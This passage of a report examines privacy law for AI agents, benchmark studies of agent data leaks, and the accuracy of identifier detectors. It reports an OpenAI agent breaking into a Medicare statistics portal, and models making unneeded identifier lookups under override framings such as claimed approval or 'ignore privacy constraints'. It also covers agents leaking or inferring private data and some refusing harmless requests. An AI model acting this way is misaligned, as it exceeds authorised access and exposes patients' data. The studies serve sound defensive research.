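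These distinctions matter less to a customer who wants compensation. Under Article 82, each controller or processor responsible for the damage is liable for all of it, so the customer can claim the whole sum from the shop. A company that pays the whole sum can recover the others' shares from them, so the shop would have to pursue its model provider separately. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or went against the controller's lawful instructions. Any company is exempt if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

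### When a hospital answers for its contractor

HHS can also penalise more than one organisation for the same HIPAA violation. According to eCFR's *Imposition of Civil Money Penalties*, HHS imposes a penalty on each covered entity or business associate that was responsible. In the translation example, the hospital sent PHI without a BAA, and the service may have stored it without the safeguards the Security Rule requires.

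Under section 160.402(c), a covered entity is also liable for violations by its agents, including its workforce and any business associate that is its agent. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of a person or company that acts for another and under its control. The hospital is likely to be liable for the actions of the developer who connected the translation service, since he was doing his job. Business associates are liable for their own staff and subcontractors in the same way.

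A signed BAA does not remove this liability, according to Hinshaw's *The Omnibus Rule Changes to HIPAA HITECH Enforcement and Penalties*, a law firm's summary. Many business associates are independent contractors, not legal agents, but whether one is an agent depends on the facts of each case, according to Cohen Healthcare Law's *HIPAA Omnibus Rule Part 3*. HHS looks mainly at whether the covered entity has the right to control how the business associate does the work, for instance by giving it instructions along the way. If the hospital can control the business associate only by amending the contract or suing, the business associate is probably not its agent.

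This test gives different results for different AI vendors. A vendor that runs an AI agent for a single hospital, and whose staff adjust it whenever the hospital asks, looks like the hospital's legal agent, so the hospital could be liable for the vendor's mistakes. A large model provider offers the same service to thousands of customers on fixed terms, so it looks more independent. The hospital's prompts instruct the provider's software, but they don't let the hospital direct how the provider secures its servers or trains its staff. The provider therefore seems to be independent, though the test predates language models and a court could disagree.

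The hospital has a defence against an HHS penalty if the violation was not due to wilful neglect and the hospital corrected it within 30 days. That period starts when the hospital knew of the violation, or would have known with reasonable diligence, so failing to look for violations does not extend it.

### The argument that these roles do not fit agents

Some lawyers doubt that roles designed for ordinary outsourcing suit agents. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* asks whether legal frameworks "generally designed with human decision-makers in mind" can apply coherently to machines that act with significant independence. *ICO Tech Futures report*, by the UK law firm Burges Salmon, points to the layers of processing that arise when an agent relies on several tools. Wired-Gov's *New ICO 'Tech Futures' report on agentic AI* notes that it may be harder to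 tell controllers from processors when several companies are involved. The ICO also lists this difficulty among the new risks of agents.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when an agent chooses who receives a record. Under the EDPB's 2021 guidelines on controllers and processors, a processor may decide technical details, such as which software to use, but only the controller may decide the essential means of processing, which include what data to process, for how long, and who may have access to them.

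Suppose the Madrid shop buys its dispute agent as a finished product, and the agent picks an address-checking service from a public directory. Nobody at the shop knew the service existed. The vendor built the agent, but nobody there chose the service or had any interest in the customer. If choosing recipients is an essential means of processing, the vendor starts to look like a controller, which neither company intended. If the shop is the only controller, it is responsible for the agent's choice, even though no person made it.

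Payment engineers similarly complain that PCI DSS was written with people and service accounts in mind. A service account is a login that a program uses for a fixed job, such as copying files every night. An agent logs in like a program, but its next action can be as hard to predict as an employee's.

Regulators hold organisations responsible for the software they choose to use, even when it behaves unpredictably. The ICO says that the duties of controllers and processors "remain applicable to organisations deploying autonomous agentic systems". In the AEPD's view, the controller decides how much autonomy the agent has. The shop let the agent choose its own services, so the shop is responsible for those choices. If the vendor is the shop's processor, the rules on sub-processors also require it to get the shop's authorisation before bringing in an address-checking service, even if software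 selected the service.

PCI SSC says an AI system should have its own credentials, limited to its task and easy to revoke, as a service account would. It also tells organisations to consider the system a potential "malicious insider" when they plan for security incidents, as they would an employee.

The reply is convincing on the question that matters most to customers and patients, because it always leaves them with an organisation to hold responsible. It is less useful to two companies trying to divide the blame. A small shop may have no way of inspecting a large vendor's agent, and probably could have done little more than read the documentation. The ICO partly accepts this. It says that suppliers must practise good governance before they sell an agent and ensure that it suits the customer's tasks, and that the end user should not always be solely responsible for the agent's governance.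 The statutory code may have to set out how the law will enforce this against suppliers.

In the meantime, a controller should not let the agent send personal data to a company the controller has never heard of, because it cannot document that company's role.

### The meeting agent in Ontario

The Ontario hospital whose doctors' discussion reached 65 people had not deployed the agent. The fullest account is the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's letter to the hospital of 27 October 2025, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025). The letter applies Ontario's health privacy law and relies on the facts the hospital reported.

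The agent belonged to a doctor who had left the hospital in June 2023. He had used his personal email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy, and the organiser never removed him from the invitation. In September 2024 he installed the agent, Otter, on his own device. He no longer attended the meetings, according to Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, but on 23 September Otter found the link in his calendar, joined a meeting about patients with liver disease and recorded it without notice.

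The doctors learned about the recording when the tool emailed them a summary and gave them access to the transcript, which contained patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. The hospital asked all 65 recipients to delete the email. Of these, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital also told the former doctor to ask Otter to delete the recording, since the account was his, but he did not respond.

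The commissioner's office wrote that the hospital, as custodian of the information, should have sent Otter its own request. It recommended that the hospital's privacy office contact outside companies directly in future, and that the host of any online meeting about patients admit each participant by hand. The letter recommends further steps and imposes no penalty.

An organisation can be responsible for records that an agent sends out even if it did not deploy the agent. In this case, a doctor who used to work at the hospital deployed the agent for himself, using a tool the hospital had not approved. The hospital was still responsible for keeping the agent out and recovering the data afterwards. It also had less legal power over Otter than over an ordinary supplier. Under HIPAA's test, Otter would probably not have been a business associate, because it was working for the doctor and not for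 the hospital.

### An agent with no right to the data

In the Australian Medicare incident, the agent's operator had no connection with the data. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public files.

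OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. In September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", though the investigation was continuing (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

If the files had contained patients' records, OpenAI could not have called itself a processor or a business associate, because it was working only for itself. By the GDPR's test, it would have been the controller of whatever its agent took, with no obvious legal basis for having it. Unlike a hospital's contractor, OpenAI also had no contract requiring it to report the incident to Services Australia. It emailed the agency on 10 September, almost three months after the break-in.

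## How much data is necessary: by job role or by individual call

All three sets of rules limit the data as well as the recipients, so a hospital can have a contract with every company its agent deals with and still send them too much. HIPAA and PCI DSS mostly set the limit by job role, and the GDPR sets it by purpose. Some researchers, and to some extent the Spanish regulator, would also apply the limit to each step an agent takes.

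### The legal tests

HIPAA's minimum necessary rule requires a covered entity or business associate to make reasonable efforts to limit the PHI it uses, discloses or requests to the minimum needed for the purpose. Organisations do this mostly through written policies. A hospital, for example, must identify which of its staff need PHI to do their jobs, which categories they need and under what conditions. A billing clerk might see diagnosis codes and insurance details but not the doctors' notes. For routine disclosures, such as prior authorisation requests, the hospital can write a standard protocol instead of assessing each one. It must review other disclosures individually, against criteria set in advance. It must not use, disclose or request a whole medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it.

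The rule does not apply when the hospital discloses PHI to a healthcare provider, or a provider requests it, for treatment. Other exceptions include disclosures to the patient, those she has authorised and those the law requires.

The treatment exemption covers only part of an agent's work. The Ohio hospital's agent can send the imaging centre a full referral because the centre is treating the patient. The request to the insurer is for payment, so the rule applies, but the hospital may accept the insurer's list of required documents as the minimum if that is reasonable. The model provider and the translation service are not healthcare providers, so the wording of the rule requires the hospital to limit what they receive, even when their work supports treatment. The rule also covers hospital staff who open charts, though a policy can give treating doctors and nurses the whole record if the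 hospital justifies it.

Hospitals wrote their role-based policies for people, so they have to decide whose limits apply to an agent. If the agent uses the login of the clerk who started the task, it can open everything the clerk can, including records unrelated to the task, and the policy may allow this. But if the agent sends PHI to a tool that no protocol covers, the disclosure is not routine, and HIPAA already requires individual review.

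Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. The UK's version, which the ICO quotes, has the same wording. Article 5(1)(c) has no exemption for medical treatment, so a hospital in Madrid must limit the data it sends even when referring a patient to another doctor. A referral for an MRI that left out the patient's pacemaker would contain too little data to be "adequate".

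Article 25 of the GDPR requires the controller to build data minimisation into its systems. The controller must adopt suitable measures when it decides how to process data and while it processes them, taking account of the state of the art, the cost and the risks. By default, its systems must process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This applies to how much data the controller collects, what it does with them, how long it stores them and who can access them.

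The AEPD applies minimisation to each operation as well as to the whole process. It says that using an agent "is not a purpose in itself", which implies that data do not become necessary just because they would be useful to the agent. In one example, an organisation wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. Its agent could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one person. Both would answer the question, but downloading the list would also mean processing everyone else's details. The AEPD would also apply a "need to know" principle to the data stores an agent may open.

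Requirement 7 of PCI DSS restricts access to card data by "business need to know", meaning the least data someone needs to do a job. A merchant must assign access by job classification and function, and its systems must deny any access that has not been granted. Accounts used by software may have only the privileges the software needs to operate. If the Madrid shop's dispute agent only needs to look up one transaction at a time, its account should not let it export every card number in the database. But under Requirement 7 the shop does not have to justify each lookup, so an unnecessary one could still comply.

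### Broad access or gradual access

The organisations and experts that the ICO consulted for its report on agents disagreed about how much access to allow. Many wanted detailed controls, so that a person or organisation could choose in advance what an agent may access for a specific purpose. Some suggested giving agents little access at first and widening it in steps once the system was shown to work correctly. Others preferred to give agents a wider variety of information from the start, while accepting that some situations need controls. They argued that context helps an agent learn, perform better and give more personalised results.

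The people the ICO consulted expect this problem to grow as developers build more open-ended agents. It is hard to list the data an agent needs when nobody knows how it will approach a task. The ICO warns organisations against avoiding this difficulty by describing their purpose so broadly that all data seems necessary.

The ICO is closer to the cautious side. It says organisations should not give agents information "just because it might be useful in the future", and must have a justifiable reason for the access. It suggests selecting tools and databases carefully, masking personal information and having the agent ask a person before it opens certain records. It also admits it is unclear which technical measures will let agents do their work while handling data appropriately.

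Nobody can predict every fact an agent will need in a complicated case, as supporters of broad access point out. But their argument depends on agents performing better with more data, which researchers can test.

### An experiment on unneeded lookups

*Accessed, never disclosed* tests part of this argument by examining whether medical agents look up a patient's identity when the task does not require it, and whether doing so improves their answers. The researchers ran 374,000 trials with five language models in May and June 2026.

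The researchers generated 100 synthetic patient records and replaced the direct identifiers with marker strings, known as canaries. Each canary looked like a real name, telephone number or Social Security number, and they recorded which test patient it belonged to so that software could find it in an answer. The agent had three tools. One returned the identifiers, and the other two returned clinical information and laboratory results without them.

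Five of the nine clinical tasks required reasoning about a patient's condition, such as assessing kidney function or checking for drug interactions. The agent could complete these without knowing who the patient was. The other four asked for an identifier, such as a date of birth or insurance number, so the agent had to use the identifier tool.

The models worked under four levels of instruction:

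- gather all available information with every tool;
- act as a diagnostic assistant, with no privacy instruction;
- access identifying data only when strictly necessary;
- follow an institutional policy, modelled on the minimum necessary rule, that restricts the identifier tool.

The researchers also framed the requests in seven ways. One was a plain request. In the other six, the user claimed to be a senior auditor, cited an emergency, demanded a particular data format, told the agent to ignore privacy constraints, asked for the full record first, or claimed without evidence that somebody had approved every tool call.

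In each trial, the agent first chose its tools and then wrote an answer from what they returned. For the five reasoning tasks, the researchers calculated a tool invocation rate, the share of trials in which the agent called the identifier tool, and a silent access rate, the share in which it called the tool but no marker string appeared in the answer. For example, if an agent called the tool in 20 of 100 trials and a marker appeared in five of those 20 answers, the tool invocation rate would be 20% and the silent access rate 15%. Someone who read only the answers would miss the 15 silent lookups.

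### How the models differed

Claude Opus 4.8 never called the identifier tool on the reasoning tasks, even when told to use every tool. GPT-5.5 called it in 20.9% of trials when given that instruction, but in only 0.51% with the plain diagnostic prompt and in none under the two restrictions. The other three models made unneeded lookups with every prompt, though far fewer when the instructions were stricter.

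| Model | Unneeded calls to the identifier tool | Silent access | Silent access under the strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two columns of figures average the three levels that did not tell the agent to gather everything.

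Few of these lookups followed a plain request. Across those three levels, DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-OSS called the tool in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials after a plain request, but in 43% to 76% when the user claimed that every call was approved. Under the strictest policy, all the remaining silent access came from trials in which the user claimed approval, told the agent to ignore the constraints or, in one case, demanded the full record.

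The averages therefore mainly reflect how easily a user can override these models' instructions, not how often the models would overreach in a normal office. Such overrides are still a practical risk, because a developer could write "all tools are approved" into a prompt template to stop an agent from hesitating, and the agent would then receive that sentence with every task.

The comparison between models is approximate because the researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with one wording of each request and the other models with five, and the reasoning settings differed. The identifier tool's description stated at every level that access was restricted. A hospital tool without that warning might receive more unneeded calls.

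Under the strictest policy, 48% to 93% of the three models' unneeded calls left no marker in the answer. A hospital that checks only its agent's answers would miss these calls, but a log of tool calls would contain them.

### What the lookups gained and what the restrictions cost

The unneeded lookups did not clearly improve the answers. GPT-5.4 scored answers for clinical completeness on a four-point scale, without being told whether the agent had looked up the patient's identity. For all three models that persisted with them, the average score was 0.002 to 0.137 points lower with the lookup, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second model scored 300 pairs of answers and agreed only moderately with GPT-5.4, so a small benefit remains possible.

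When the user claimed that every call had approval, DeepSeek's answers scored 0.86 points higher with the lookup than without it. But a quarter of its responses without the lookup contained only the code for a tool call and no clinical answer. Excluding empty and code-only responses reduced the difference to 0.71 points.

This is evidence against giving a clinical agent identifiers by default. It is much weaker evidence against broad access in general, because a passport number was unlikely to help with kidney disease. People who favour more context usually mean a patient's history or a customer's earlier complaints, and the experiment did not withhold anything like that.

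A short instruction to access identifying data only when strictly necessary also led Claude Opus 4.8 to skip 15.4% of the lookups that the identifier tasks required. An agent that fails to check a date of birth could attach a result to the wrong patient. The problem did not arise under the stricter policy, so a hospital might do better to specify when its agent must look up an identifier than to tell it to be careful.

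### The results with a gate

The researchers also tested three gates, none of which could see the patient's identifiers. They collected 5,188 identifier-tool calls that DeepSeek had proposed under the strictest policy. Of these, 1,356 were unneeded and 3,832 were required.

| Gate | Unneeded calls allowed | Required calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek checking its own calls | 12 of 1,356 (0.9%) | 48 of 3,832 (1.3%) |
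| Claude Opus 4.8 checking DeepSeek's calls | 0 | 22 of 3,832 (0.6%) |
| A fixed rule for each type of task | 0 | 0 |

Without a gate, silent access occurred in 3.7% of trials on the reasoning tasks, and each gate cut this almost to zero. But the researchers had given the gates the same criterion they used to label the tasks. The fixed rule used the labels themselves, so it could not make a mistake. *Accessed, never disclosed* therefore describes the results as an upper bound. A hospital would first have to decide which tasks need identifiers, which would be harder with clinical notes that mix names and medical facts. The researchers also did not test whether the gates wrongly blocked required lookups when a user tried to override the policy.

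The researchers describe judging necessity for each tool call as "a stricter data-minimization rule" that an institution may choose to impose, rather than a legal test. Assessing a patient's kidneys is treatment, and a doctor's role normally includes access to the patient's name, so an unneeded lookup inside the hospital might not break HIPAA. The hospital would find it harder to justify sending the patient's Social Security number to the model provider, which receives whatever the tool returns.

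The experiment's test was too lenient in one respect. The identifier tool returned ten fields at once, so when an agent needed a telephone number, it also received the patient's Social Security and passport numbers, and the call still counted as necessary.

### Oversharing before the final answer

Tools that return too much data were also a major problem in a March 2026 test. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 62 tasks for an invented user called Emma. In one, Emma asks her assistant to tell her manager that she is sick. The agent needs the manager's contact details, but Emma's calendar and email also return information about fertility treatment.

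Depending on the model, between 24% and 40% of final outputs revealed information inappropriately. But 82% to 94% of the tasks involved an inappropriate transfer at some stage, most often in Emma's instructions or the tools' replies, and less often in the agents' requests to the tools.

The higher figures depend on the counting method. A language model that judged each transfer found problems in 82% of GPT-5's tasks, while a keyword search found them in 53%. The figures also include Emma telling her assistant more than it needed, which no limit on the agent would prevent. An organisation that checks only what its agent sends out would still miss many of these transfers, so it also has to limit what its tools return.

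Organisations that divide work among several agents can also check what data the agents pass to each other. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, February 2026) tested pairs of agents in which one delegated work to the other. It used five models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large and two versions of GPT-4o) and 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contained 29 sensitive fields, of which the task required three.

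At least one unnecessary field appeared in 27% of the final answers, 47% of the shared memories and 69% of the messages between the agents. In a smaller sample of 100 scenarios for each model, the agents also sent unnecessary data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of cases. A single agent leaked unnecessary data in 43% of its final answers, so dividing the work reduced leaks in the answers but added other places where data could leak.

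In about 60% of the runs in which anything leaked, the leak was in a message or memory but not in the final answer, so a check of final answers would miss it. The paper's abstract gives the share of violations missed as 41.7%, but that is the share of all runs. Messages leaked just as often in the half of the scenarios without an attack as in the half with one. A smaller test of four popular agent frameworks, also without attacks, found leaks in only 28% to 35% of messages, so the rate depends heavily on the scenarios.

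El Yagoubi and colleagues do not claim that every such message is a breach. If both agents run on the same rented model, the provider may already have the whole chart, in which case the message reveals nothing new to it. The disclosure is more serious if the second agent belongs to another company or can use tools that the first cannot. In a trial of 120 scenarios, removing unnecessary fields from messages and memory cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

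Privacy instructions involve a similar trade-off. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, March 2025) tested web agents on 246 tasks, using working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a site for software developers. Each agent received a conversation or document that mixed useful facts with irrelevant private ones. One agent, asked to approve a colleague's code with a short comment, also mentioned another person's upcoming absence in the comment.

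The six models were versions of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They leaked in 10% to 46% of tasks, and in 6% to 18% after the researchers added privacy instructions with worked examples. Task success fell by two to six percentage points, mostly because agents refused harmless requests. The instructions helped most with forum posts. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 posting tasks without the instructions and in 18 with them. For messages sent through a shop's contact form, the number fell only from 22 to 16 out of 42. A shop that wants its agent to write to customers should therefore test the instructions on those messages.

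A model's answers about privacy are a poor guide to how it handles data during tasks. GPT-4o answered correctly 92% of the time when researchers asked whether it could share a fact, but it avoided leaks in only 64% of tasks. The paper concludes that asking models leads to overestimates of how well they protect privacy in practice, but its comparison appears to use the task-success scores by mistake. With the correct scores, both Llama models did better on the tasks than on the questions.

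### A list of permitted facts for each tool

The choice between limits by role and limits by call is less stark if an organisation decides in advance what each tool may receive. Hu and colleagues, who tested agents on invented business workflows, wrote such a table for every workflow. Their example for an outpatient visit has five tools:

| Fact | Registration | Payment | Prescription | Notification | Handoff to another team |
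|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Telephone number | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Symptom | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Insurance type | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Last digits of card | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Medication pickup number | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Status of the visit | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The table makes it possible to define oversharing precisely. For each fact and each call, let D be 1 if the fact appears in the call and 0 if it does not. Let A be 1 if the table permits the tool to receive that fact and 0 if it does not. The agent has overshared whenever

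D × (1 − A) = 1.

A symptom in the payment call scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, so it counts as oversharing, while the same symptom in the prescription call scores 0. A global list of sensitive facts could not capture this difference. The agents overshared most in support tickets, where they made 51% of the possible unnecessary disclosures, and in handoffs, where they made 35%.

A hospital could use the same table to meet several legal duties. Each column resembles the access policy that HIPAA requires for a job role, and the column for the insurer's portal could serve as the standard protocol for a routine disclosure. The table also sets a limit for each operation, as the AEPD recommends. Article 25 of the GDPR takes account of cost and the state of the art, so as software that enforces these limits, such as ToolMinimize, becomes cheap and fast, controllers may find it harder to argue that the limits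 are impractical.

Somebody still has to decide what goes in the table. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, the researchers classified the tasks themselves from clinical guidelines, without asking clinicians to check. El Yagoubi and colleagues had two specialists in each field rate every fact. *AgentCIScope* (2026) takes its limits from written privacy policies. A hospital would probably need both its privacy officer and its clinicians to make these decisions, because a privacy officer may not know which parts of a patient's history the insurer needs. It would also need a way to approve exceptions. *Accessed, never disclosed* recommends letting staff override a block if they record a reason, since they may otherwise look for ways around it.

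### When permitted facts add up to a secret

Even with a good table of permitted data, an agent can combine permitted facts into a conclusion that none of them reveals alone. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu et al., 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to prepare an expense report. The agent finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card identifying the guest as a competitor's recruiter, and a web search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. In the report, which goes to the employee's manager, the agent mentions that the employee may be looking for another job.

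TOP-Bench, first published in December 2025 and since revised, contains 1,000 invented cases, each with six possible tools. The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and two Qwen3 models. On average, the models completed 98% of the tasks but revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of their answers. That rate rose from 79% when the conclusion required two tools' replies to 93% when it required five.

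These figures show that models rarely recognise an inferred secret as something to leave out. They do not measure how often this happens in real offices, because every case was designed to contain a secret that the agent could work out. With step-by-step reasoning turned on, four models still revealed the secret in 81% of answers, and the best of three privacy instructions reduced this only to 70%. Extra training on similar cases cut one Qwen model's rate from 78% to 65%.

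The ICO is concerned about this kind of inference, particularly when it produces information about someone's health or another specially protected subject. An organisation should assess whether its agent could infer such facts, even if the task has nothing to do with them. If so, the organisation needs a legal basis for using them, or it can restrict the agent's ability to infer them.

Limiting the agent to the tools it needs would not be enough. In TOP-Bench, each tool reply the task required also contained part of the secret, and two models still revealed the secret in 85.5% of answers even with the unnecessary tools removed. Removing unneeded fields from the replies might work better. In the expense example, the agent needs the date and cost of the lunch, but not the guest's job.

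## What a missed identifier means for compliance

Placeholders and gates both rely on software that finds identifiers in text. When the software misses one, a patient's name or a card number goes to another company with the rest of the call. Whether the hospital or shop has broken a rule depends on which rules apply, who received the data and what else the text contained.

### How detectors work

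The simplest detectors use patterns that describe an identifier's format. The pattern for a US Social Security number is three digits, two digits and four digits, joined by hyphens. Pattern matching is fast and gives the same result every time, but it cannot find names, which have no fixed format.

Some numbers also contain a check digit, as card numbers do under the Luhn checksum. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. The number passes if the total is a multiple of ten. Whatever the first 15 digits are, only one final digit works, so about one random 16-digit number in ten passes. If the Madrid shop handled 10,000 order and parcel numbers of that length a day, a detector that checked only the length and the checksum would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day.

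The surrounding words can settle many of these cases. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) gives the example of a message that calls 4111 1111 1111 1111 an order number. The digits pass the checksum, but the message shows that they are not a card number. The paper's detector flags a number that fails the checksum if the text calls it a card number. This helps with scanned documents, where software may misread one digit although the image still shows the real number.

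An organisation can also search for details it already has. A hospital knows its patient's name, date of birth and record number, so it can look for those exact values, but it may not know the names of her relatives or of a doctor elsewhere.

Many tools find unfamiliar names with a trained entity recogniser, a model that has learned from labelled text to recognise names and places by the words around them. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 100 invented résumés. Pattern matching and a search for the applicant's own name found 88.9% of the personal details and missed only referees' names. Adding the recogniser raised this to 100% and took about 13 milliseconds per résumé, while a typical call to the language model took nine seconds. The résumés shared one layout and only five referees' names, so real documents would be harder.

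Software can also use a general language model to list the identifiers in a text, then find and replace each one. The model can recognise details that depend on context, but it is slower and may list items that are not in the text. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) describes a tool that ignores these invented items and returns nothing if any of its detectors fails. It runs on one graphics card inside the hospital and takes 0.4 seconds for a short nursing note or 7.5 seconds for a discharge summary.

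### What recall and precision measure

Recall is the share of real identifiers that a detector finds. Precision is the share of its findings that are real:

Recall = identifiers found ÷ all identifiers in the text

Precision = identifiers found ÷ everything the detector flagged

Suppose a set of notes contains 100 identifiers and a detector flags 120 passages, of which 96 are identifiers. Its recall is 96% and its precision is 80%. A detector that flagged every word would be useless despite its perfect recall.

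High recall can still leave many leaks. Suppose the Ohio hospital cleans 2,000 notes a day, each containing eight identifiers. With 99% recall, the software misses about 160 of the 16,000 identifiers. If the misses are independent, the chance that it finds all eight in a note is 0.99⁸, or 92.3%. The number of notes that leak at least one identifier is therefore

2,000 × (1 − 0.99⁸) ≈ 155.

At 99.9% recall, about 16 notes leak each day. The hospital would need about 99.994% recall to reduce this to one a day.

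Misses are unlikely to be independent, because a detector that fails to recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it throughout the note. The same 160 misses could then fall in as few as 20 notes, each of which would reveal far more about the patient.

### Accuracy on clinical notes

Burkin compared his own tool with several others on two collections from a Boston hospital. One had 1,307 nursing notes containing 889 identifiers, and the other had 494 discharge summaries containing 29,023 identifiers. Both collections already had realistic substitutes in place of the patients' real details.

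| Detector | Nursing notes: recall | Nursing notes: precision | Discharge summaries: recall | Discharge summaries: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burkin's tool: language model, entity recogniser and patterns | 98.9% | 54.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |
| Burkin's tool: language model and patterns | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| deid, an older rule-based tool | 97.3% | 72.6% | 92.1% | 95.8% |
| Stanford/Penn, a trained recogniser | 96.1% | 63.6% | 73.8% | 98.3% |
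| Philter, another rule-based tool | 91.5% | 6.7% | 99.4% | 72.5% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 32.9% | 59.2% | 28.8% | 96.4% |

The results depend heavily on the text. The Stanford/Penn recogniser did much worse on the discharge summaries because it missed most of the names Burkin had inserted where the original type of identifier was unclear. It found more than 99% of the rest, so the way he built the test may explain much of the drop. The older tool deid did well on the nursing notes partly because its lists came from those notes. OpenAI's filter uses its own definition of private information, which may partly explain its low recall.

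Long documents are also more likely to leak identifiers. The discharge summaries contained an average of 59 identifiers each. Burkin's full tool missed 1,371 identifiers in the summaries, almost three per summary, but only ten in all the nursing notes. If a tool caught 99% of identifiers and its misses were independent, it would still miss at least one in about 45% of documents with 59 identifiers.

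These recall figures are also too high by HIPAA's standard, because Burkin counted an identifier as found if the tool removed any part of it. Philter removed at least part of 99.4% of the identifiers in the discharge summaries, but only 83% of their characters. A text that still contains part of an identifier fails Safe Harbor, HIPAA's checklist of 18 types of identifier.

Asking the same language model to review its own findings did not help. In Burkin's development tests, the model rejected about a quarter of the real identifiers.

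*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 100 real cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital, which contained 5,322 marked identifiers. Pattern matching alone found 57% of them, two specialised tools found 76% and 80%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96% with 88% precision. Dates made up 72% of the identifiers, so the overall figures are a poor guide to performance on rarer types. The best language models found 50% to 78% of the miscellaneous identifiers, such as pager codes.

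The human annotators had missed some identifiers too, including operating-room codes and the names of hospital buildings. An expert reviewed 49 disputed examples and judged all of them to be PHI. When the researchers corrected the labels on the ten notes with the most disagreement, Sonnet's measured recall on those notes fell from 97% to 85%, although its output had hardly changed. A hospital that tests a detector against its own staff's labels could therefore overestimate the detector's recall.

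### Accuracy on financial text and tool arguments

Hsu and Berlin of Cisco tested how well detectors find nine kinds of number and address. They set each detector to flag each category wrongly in no more than 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. At that setting, their model found 97.6% of card numbers in one set of invented text and 99.7% in another. A larger detector from Nvidia matched it on the second set but found only 68.5% on the first.

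Hsu and Berlin's model found at least 97% of card, Social Security and tax numbers in English and five other European languages, but only 65% in Hindi and Telugu. Its recall on Social Security numbers was 92% when measured against Hsu and Berlin's own labels but 24% against the original ones, which included many numbers that nothing in the text identified as Social Security numbers.

General-purpose detectors do badly on tests with many different types of data. *PIIBench* (2026) combines ten collections, including financial and multilingual text. *Fine-Tuning Over Architectural Complexity* (2026) reports that the best published detector had an F1 score of 0.17 on a corrected version of the benchmark. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A model trained for the benchmark scored 0.65. Most of the published detectors were not designed to find every type of data in the test,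 so a low score does not mean that they miss most card numbers.

Detection tools also miss identifiers in scanned documents. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a large document collection, tested four products on documents containing Social Security numbers. Presidio, an open-source toolkit, detected 97% of these documents, Google's product 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft Azure's 70%. The audit recorded 11 types of sensitive data, including seven that none of the four products could detect.

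Tool arguments contain less ordinary prose than these documents, which makes names harder to find. *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) tested detectors on 2,000 invented descriptions of payments by AI agents. Pattern matching found every email address, card number, international bank account number and Social Security number, but the test contained only 28 card numbers, so the result for those is weaker evidence. Pattern matching found no names, and an entity recogniser found only 55% of them. The recogniser could identify "John Smith" in a sentence but not "john-smith" in a web address, which lacks capitals and neighbouring words. Li and Xu's ToolMinimize found 43% of direct identifiers with patterns and 74% with an entity recogniser.

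False alarms can also outnumber real findings when few messages contain personal data. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) used a language model to search 14,104 pieces of website data in JSON, a format also common in tool calls. The model flagged 1,958, but reviewers found personal data in only 148, a precision of under 8%. Most false alarms were public details, such as a company's telephone number, which the researchers had told the model to ignore.

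### Clues that no pattern describes

Some revealing details do not look like identifiers. Software can search for the names of sensitive facilities, like the cancer centre in Li and Xu's weather example, but every list of them is incomplete, and many clues have meaning only locally. Palacios and colleagues found that Sonnet often left in "TCH", the abbreviation for Texas Children's Hospital. Naming four kinds of local identifier in the instructions reduced these misses from 61 to 13, but the model then removed more ordinary text.

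A note with no listed identifiers can still help someone work out who the patient is. Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Paradox of De-identification* (2026), using 222,949 notes from a New York hospital. They removed identifiers with Philter, then trained a small language model to guess six facts from the remaining text, including the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance. They then looked for patients who matched the guesses and picked one at random. The best version of this attack would identify the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times the rate for a baseline of simple guesses.

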